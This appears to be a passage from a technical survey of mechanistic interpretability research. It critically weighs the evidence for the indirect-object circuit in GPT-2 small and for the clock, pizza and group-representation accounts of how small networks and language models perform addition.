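When the logits are the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) lowers the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raises it. The first three are the name movers. A head attends to earlier positions according to how well its query matches their keys, and its values determine what it copies from there. Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 influence them. They traced back through those four heads' values and keys, and then through the keys of the induction heads, to the earliest parts of the circuit.

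| Class | Heads | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | On the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | On the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | On the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
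| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a token position instead of heads.

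### Membership and role

Path patching identifies head 9.9 as part of the circuit, but it doesn't show that the head copies names to the output. Patching the head would also reduce the logit difference if the head normally lowered the logit for "John" and had no effect on the logit for "Mary".

The evidence for the label comes from other measurements. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more they attend to a name, the more their output points towards that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also checked the weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends there, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared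 with less than 20% for an average head.

This is good evidence for copying, but weaker evidence that the heads specialise in names, since the weight test used only names. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the regular and backup name movers raised the score of the correct next token. These heads may well be general copying heads that copy names here because the task requires a name.

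The S-inhibition heads have even better evidence for their role. They could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself, or by passing on the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in all four heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping the first two names leaves "John" as the repeated name but makes the position signal point to where "Mary" stands in the original prompt. The logit differences were:

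| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model gives "John" the higher probability. Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $n$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. Then $2.31p + 0.99n$ fits the six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The heads therefore carry both signals, and the position signal has the larger effect.

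This experiment is close to an interchange intervention. It also meets Harding's third condition for representation, because false information about the position makes the model err in the predicted direction. Since the experiment replaces whole head outputs, it avoids an illusion that can arise when researchers patch only a chosen subspace of an activation.

Other labels have less evidence supporting them. Among the duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random text, but 0.10 does not. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check whether these heads' weights detect matching tokens and copy positions. They also didn't investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal, which such heads were not previously known to do. Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble the regular ones.

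Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit accepts the name-mover label because the weights support it, although the same site uses the label as its main example of upward drift. Its grid leaves the interchange row blank and shows no valid evidence for any algorithmic claim, which seems too harsh given the position experiment. The page also says the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads was inferred from the order of the layers, but Wang and colleagues tested it by path patching.

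### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit with mean ablation, averaging activations over prompts with three unrelated names. They averaged within each template, so the replacement activations keep the grammar and the fact that a name comes next but lose the repetition that distinguishes John from Mary.

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $X$ is ablated. Faithfulness is $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which came to 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56. The often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance comes from this result. It measures sufficiency, but *Case Study* also lists it as the drop when the circuit is ablated, which is a different experiment. The score also depends on leaving the MLP blocks intact. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block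 after the first, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task by themselves.

Faithfulness was a poor way to choose between circuits. A 13-head circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit.

The second test, completeness, asks whether the circuit and the model respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

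$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a model has two redundant routes and the researcher has found only one, removing that route leaves her circuit with nothing and the model unharmed, which exposes the omission. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the full circuit, while the simpler circuit did much worse. But a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. On this search the simpler circuit did about as badly as the full one. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, so they don't reveal what the circuit is missing.

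Minimality asks whether each head $v$ earns its place. For every $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low bar. The researcher may choose whichever $K$ makes the head look important, and the absolute value means that a head can pass by making the score worse. Head 9.6 is an odd case. With the other two name movers already gone, removing it raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

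Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but the result also shows a limit of the three-step algorithm. When both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has no name to output, but the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability on about three prompts in four.

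### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. By the usual formula, the name movers' necessity is 0.05. Someone who had run only that experiment would probably have left the name movers out of the circuit.

This happened because the outputs of other heads changed. Several heads that had contributed little began to push the model toward the correct name. The negative name movers pushed against that name less, and one of them, 10.7, even began to push toward it. Path patching had found large effects because it freezes the other heads, which prevents these changes.

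McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call the two measurements the direct effect and the total effect. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when everything else stays at its original value, and its total effect is the change when later components can respond. They compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, ablating one layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers contributing more, and part from MLP blocks suppressing the leading answer less than they normally do.

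Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout. So dropout is not required for this behaviour, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation, which they call self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

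$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the right token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found such repair in models of several families and sizes. It is incomplete on average and varies a lot from one token to the next, and sometimes it overshoots, so that the model does better without the head.

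Some of it involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later head or MLP block responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

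Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair.

A head with a small ablation effect may therefore do nothing, or other heads may take over its work when it is ablated. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this compensation is more likely for important components. Measuring a head's direct effect helps to separate the two cases, but it can't replace ablation because it misses the effects a head has through other heads. For example, the S-inhibition heads influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

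### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on seemingly minor details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with variations.

Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the scores were much higher. When they also took the circuit's token positions into account, the median score was "well over 100%", even though this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

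Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the score, though the drop was significant for nodes but not for edges. Ignoring token positions also lowered it. *Case Study* reports scores from 87% down to below 50%. Miller and colleagues describe a wider range, from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Another method is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89%, and the second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or about 138%. The second method also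 gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

One reply is that each ablation tests something different, so the scores needn't agree. Miller and colleagues largely accept this. Zero ablation removes everything, including the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that still works under it must compute that too. Mean ablation over the three-name prompts supplies that information, so it tests only how the model picks the right name.

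Miller and colleagues demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the connection essential, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and makes the connection irrelevant. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model and another like it, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the team defined the correct circuits with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

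This reply works well for the choice between zero and mean ablation, but less well for the other choices. For example, faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, yet a researcher who uses a larger sample is still asking the same question about the model. Results also still vary between prompts after the researcher has chosen an ablation.

### Statistical tests and benchmarks

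A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a different team from the one that reviewed superposition, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt.
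- *Independence*: with the circuit knocked out, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied these to two compiled circuits, whose correct structure is known, and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
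|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (two-layer model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings (four-layer model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than for years (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, since the paper's appendix credits only the induction and compiled circuits with minimality.

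The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, below the 40% to 60% required for equivalence, though this was still the best result of the four. The test is severe because it ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that fell short by a hundredth of a logit on every prompt would fail. The minimality result is more informative. About 20% of the circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of edges and could make a backup head matter by removing other heads first.

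Passing the independence test means only that the test found no dependence. A circuit could pass because there was too little data, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a real dependence.

They also ran two easier tests against random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking it out did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. It even did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement activations came from prompts with other names. They concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

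*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares methods for finding circuits rather than the circuits themselves. Its results support attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components without ablating each one separately. They give less support to using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations into interpretable features, to locate variables that researchers already know about. The paper presents MIB as a "living benchmark" that is expected to be revised. A common benchmark makes scores comparable, but if Miller and colleagues are right, the ranking still depends on which ablation and metric the benchmark uses.

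### Supported and untested claims

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads are sufficient for the task | Supported on these templates, under mean ablation of heads and with the MLP blocks intact |
| The circuit includes everything the model uses | Contradicted by the greedy search and the independence test |
| Every part of the circuit is needed | Weak support for heads; about 20% of edges are dispensable |
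| The name movers copy the name they attend to | Supported by attention patterns and weights |
| The name movers specialise in names | Untested, and their behaviour on random tokens counts against it |
| The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" | Supported by patching |
| The model follows the three-step algorithm | Supported in outline, but incomplete when both names repeat |
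| The circuit is specific to this task | Not tested by Wang and colleagues; later researchers tried it on another task |
| Other models use the same circuit | Mostly untested |

On the last claim, Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again acted directly on the logits, but some of them attended to neither name. *Case Study* adds that nobody has reported whether the circuit reappears when GPT-2 small is retrained from a different random start, or whether amplifying the circuit's signals can steer the model towards a chosen name.

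## Addition and the reading of algorithms from weights

A claim about the steps a model follows is hard to settle when nobody can list all of the model's inputs, which was part of the problem with the indirect-object circuit. Modular addition has few enough inputs to list. Adding modulo $P$ means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by $P$, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which allows only 113² = 12,769 prompts, and claimed to have recovered its full algorithm. Other researchers have since found networks that give the same answers by a different method, so the task is a good test of what evidence a claim about an algorithm needs.

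### A score built from cosines

The network reads "a b =" and produces a logit for each answer $c$ from 0 to 112. It has four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. It memorised these first, and got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes over the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

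According to their account, the network places each number on several circles and adds by rotating. Take one circle, with frequency $k$, and let $w = 2\pi k/P$. The embedding turns $a$ into the pair $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, which is the point at angle $wa$, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and MLP block combine the two points into one at the sum of the angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
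$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

For each candidate $c$, the output weights then multiply these by $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ and add the results:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The network does this on several circles at once, and their contributions add up in the logits:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $P$ and every cosine equals 1. The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, because angles already wrap around.

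Suppose $P = 7$ and the network has to add 3 and 5, so the right answer is 1. These are the scores for every $c$, with each $\alpha_k$ set to 1:

| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ only | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=1,2,3$ together | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one circle, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score almost as high. At $P = 113$, they would score 0.998 on the circle with $k = 1$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this weakness as the reason for using several circles. Each circle has different near misses. Frequency 14 hardly separates answers that are 8 apart, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn, but frequency 35 gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of −0.99. A handful of circles is therefore enough, and the trained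 network used frequencies 14 and 35 and three others.

### What each measurement showed

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. They found substantial weight at only six of 56 frequencies. This shows the format in which the network stores numbers, but not that later layers use that format, and they make little use of one of the six frequencies. The other five ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are the network's key frequencies.

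Finding no such sparse pattern would be weaker evidence, because the result depends on which waves the researcher looks for. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a transform that suits addition but not multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents 2 and 4. When the paper arranged the numbers by exponent, the embeddings became sparse and the neurons fell into groups by frequency.

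The weights show more about the last step of the algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the map from the 512 neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole map. This is a fact about the parameters, so it holds for every input, but it doesn't show what the neurons send along those directions. Nanda and colleagues had to run the network to find that out. The neurons' output along each direction was approximately a multiple of $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained between 93% and 98% of its variance.

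They next fitted formulas to the neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The neurons of each frequency also wrote to the logits only at that frequency. This suggests that the network handles each circle separately, which the score formula alone would not show. A good fit could still miss the part of the activation that affects the output, so they replaced all 433 activations with the fitted expressions. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

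Finally, they ablated frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing other frequencies did not raise it. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also removed the ten output directions from the MLP activations, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess among 113 answers (about 4.73). So the five frequencies are necessary, and together they are sufficient. These results show which information the network uses, but any algorithm that relied on the same five circles could pass these tests.

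The improvement after ablation fits their account of grokking. During training, they tracked the loss with only the key frequencies left in the logits, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. The second began to rise after about 1,400 passes, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat until about 9,400. The circuit was therefore forming long before it improved the answers on unseen pairs. After that, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed most of what the network had memorised. Frequencies outside the key five may be the remains of this memorisation, which would explain why the network does better without them. However, the researchers could compute these measures only because they already knew the final network's key frequencies, and they note that they cannot predict when grokking will occur.

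### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and found another algorithm, the pizza, which also starts from numbers on a circle. Where the clock adds the two angles, the pizza averages the two points. The midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

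The midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$ lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$. If we divide the disc into slices, the slice containing the midpoint gives the answer.

The midpoint has half the required angle, and it may be on either side of the centre, because the factor in front can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ doubles the angle. A network can compute them easily, since the standard ReLU neuron outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and two such neurons make an absolute value. The resulting score is

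$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Since that factor is the same for every $c$ and is never negative, it doesn't change which answer wins on a single circle, unless it is zero. It changes by how much. With $P = 7$ and $k = 1$, several sums have the answer 1, and the two algorithms give that answer different scores:

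| Sum | 4 + 4 | 0 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm is weakest when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices meet.

If both networks are always right, they give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues used two further measurements to tell their algorithms apart.

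The first measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit changes when the embedding of $a$ changes slightly with how it changes when the embedding of $b$ changes in the same way. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the effects should be identical. In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The other measurement, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It divides their typical spread among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by their spread among all pairs, so it is low when the difference accounts for most of the variation.

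Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant (Model A) with an ordinary one (Model B):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

Symmetric gradients follow almost directly from Model A's design, because constant attention adds the two embeddings. These gradients rule out the clock algorithm but don't establish the pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues likewise treat distance irrelevance as the deciding measure for the pizza. They also kept one circle at a time in Model A's embedding and fitted both formulas to the logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three circles, and the clock formula about 75%.

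The 75% shows that a good fit can mislead when there is no alternative formula to compare it with. The clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly, because the two scores differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the clock's terms explained at least 93% of each output direction. That is more than they would explain in a pure pizza network, so the evidence favours the clock, though Nanda and colleagues had no pizza formula to compare it with.

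The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied attention smoothly from constant to ordinary and found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the transition occurred closer to ordinary attention. Some networks near the transition may use both algorithms, with different circles for each. Many others fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The clock and the pizza are therefore only the best-understood solutions, and the pizza is a family of circuits that Zhong and colleagues define by the pattern of their logits.

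### One account for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, since 91 = 7 × 13, the only number below 91 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is where the cosets intersect.

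A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of $c$ are $c-8$ and $c+8$. A neuron with that frequency may respond to a run of answers such as $c-16$, $c-8$, $c$, $c+8$ and $c+16$. The network gets the right answer by combining runs from several frequencies, because only $c$ is in all of them.

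They prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose the score is a sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance. The required number grows with the logarithm of $n$, and the numbers of frequencies in the networks they trained followed a logarithmic curve closely. The theorem uses the clock's score, though, so it doesn't directly cover the pizza's extra factor.

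McCracken and colleagues ran broader experiments than the earlier papers. They trained transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers, on prime and composite moduli, and fitted each neuron's input with waves. In the first layer, one wave in $a$ plus one in $b$ fitted well in every architecture, and the networks generally stayed accurate when the fitted waves replaced the neurons. Fitting the later layers of the transformers also required waves in $a+b$. With modulus 66, networks used frequencies that divide it more often than others, as the theory suggests. For example, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers and so picks out an exact coset.

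In one comparison offered as evidence for the equivalence, neurons from a clock, a pizza and an MLP network trace the same curve when $b$ is fixed at 5. For any fixed $b$, $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\cos wa + \cos wb$ are both waves in $a$, so this comparison can't distinguish multiplication from addition. The fits over all pairs are better evidence. If they are right, even clock networks only add waves at the input to the first MLP layer, and something else must account for Model B's asymmetric gradients.

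McCracken and colleagues compare the two algorithms to breadth-first search written with a linked list or with a queue. The comparison is fair, but the shared description doesn't predict whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$ or whether the gradients are symmetric, as the earlier description did. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly states the hypothesis that both kinds of network compute the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. Whether that makes them one algorithm depends on whether the claim includes the intermediate steps, which it normally does when a paper names a specific procedure.

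### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs and in which every combination can be undone. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. Researchers trained the same kind of small network on $S_5$ and again disagreed about the algorithm it learned.

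Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock to other groups. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In the paper's account, the network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and the trace is then $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the clock's score up to a constant factor.

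Stander and colleagues (2024) examined the same task and described a process of elimination based on cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the coset is the set of all rearrangements that send object $i$ to position $j$. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement is in this set. Otherwise the neuron can fire, which raises the scores of the answers outside the set.

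Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but hadn't worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step as a black box, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly. The missing structure is a small set of vectors $\mathcal{B}$ that the matrices $\rho$ merely permute. For $S_5$ the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit's score for $z$ is

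$$-\sum_{b,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top(b-b')\right],$$

where $a$ is now a fixed vector. If $z$ is correct, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ is the identity matrix, and the products $b^\top b'$ are largest when $b = b'$. In exactly those cases the ReLU factor is zero. The circuit subtracts products, so the correct answer avoids the largest subtractions and tends to get the highest score.

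This account also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other, which the older accounts had not explained. The smallest vector set has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. Since a circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, it needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

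Wu and colleagues tested the coset explanation and their own by turning each into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program takes the real network and an explanation, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the two networks' logits can differ. If the idealised network's logit for the right answer is at least 5 higher than any other, and the differences can shrink that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. A good explanation should let the program prove high accuracy in less time than it would take to run the network on every input.

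They tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was almost 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. In many of the failures, the network's weights did not match the explanation. Among the 55 networks that did match, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure is biased upward because it leaves out networks that Wu and colleagues identified as exceptions after the proof had failed, but they did learn from the failures which networks they had misunderstood.

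A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against one, because the method of calculating the bound may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues think the reverse is true of causal interventions, which can refute an explanation but do little to confirm one that passes. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset account. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not have been using cosets as described, the results came out in the same direction.

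### Checking every step

For a network that always adds correctly, any correct procedure for addition will match its outputs, including counting up from $a$ one step at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore require an explanation to match the network at each stage. They divide the network into a sequence of steps and write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The explanation must then pass four tests, each on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs:

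| | Compare the intermediate values | Put the program's value into the network and compare outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |
| All steps up to this point | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |

The bottom row tests whether errors accumulate. If a program has ten steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues compare Nanda and colleagues' first three lines of evidence to Axiom 2 and the ablations to Axiom 4. The original paper does not test Axioms 1 and 3, so it checks the individual components but not whether errors accumulate when they run in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues then tested the modular-addition account and a new account of a transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. They report that both accounts satisfy the axioms.

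The tests are easy to run, because the researcher only has to count failures on a sample of inputs and put a confidence interval around the failure rate. They are also stricter than comparing outputs, but much depends on the translations. As with interchange interventions, an unrestricted map can perform the computation itself, here by adding $a$ and $b$ before the network has. The program's level of detail matters too. If its middle step is just "the sum modulo $P$", a network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm could both pass, so passing wouldn't show which algorithm a network uses. Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but accept that they may not always be sufficient.

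### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models trained on text also learn addition, though ordinary rather than modular. Researchers cannot list every input to these models or easily describe every neuron. Three accounts of how the models add seem to conflict.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. As part of their evidence, they classify neurons by the inputs that activate them and the number tokens they promote. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". They label it with two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. Its ten most promoted tokens also include 948 and 891, which fit neither label. This sort of evidence describes single neurons and, as with group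 operations, such a description can be accurate without showing how the neurons combine.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with the clock algorithm. This generalised helix combines a position along a line with positions on several circles. They suggest that models could add using the line alone but gain accuracy from the circles, much as people do better with decimal digits than with a slide rule. In preliminary tests on one of the models, GPT-J, adding along the line would have been considerably less accurate because the linear part of the representation is noisy. However, a helical representation would suit the pizza algorithm as well as the clock algorithm, so evidence for the clock has to come from how the model combines the two numbers.

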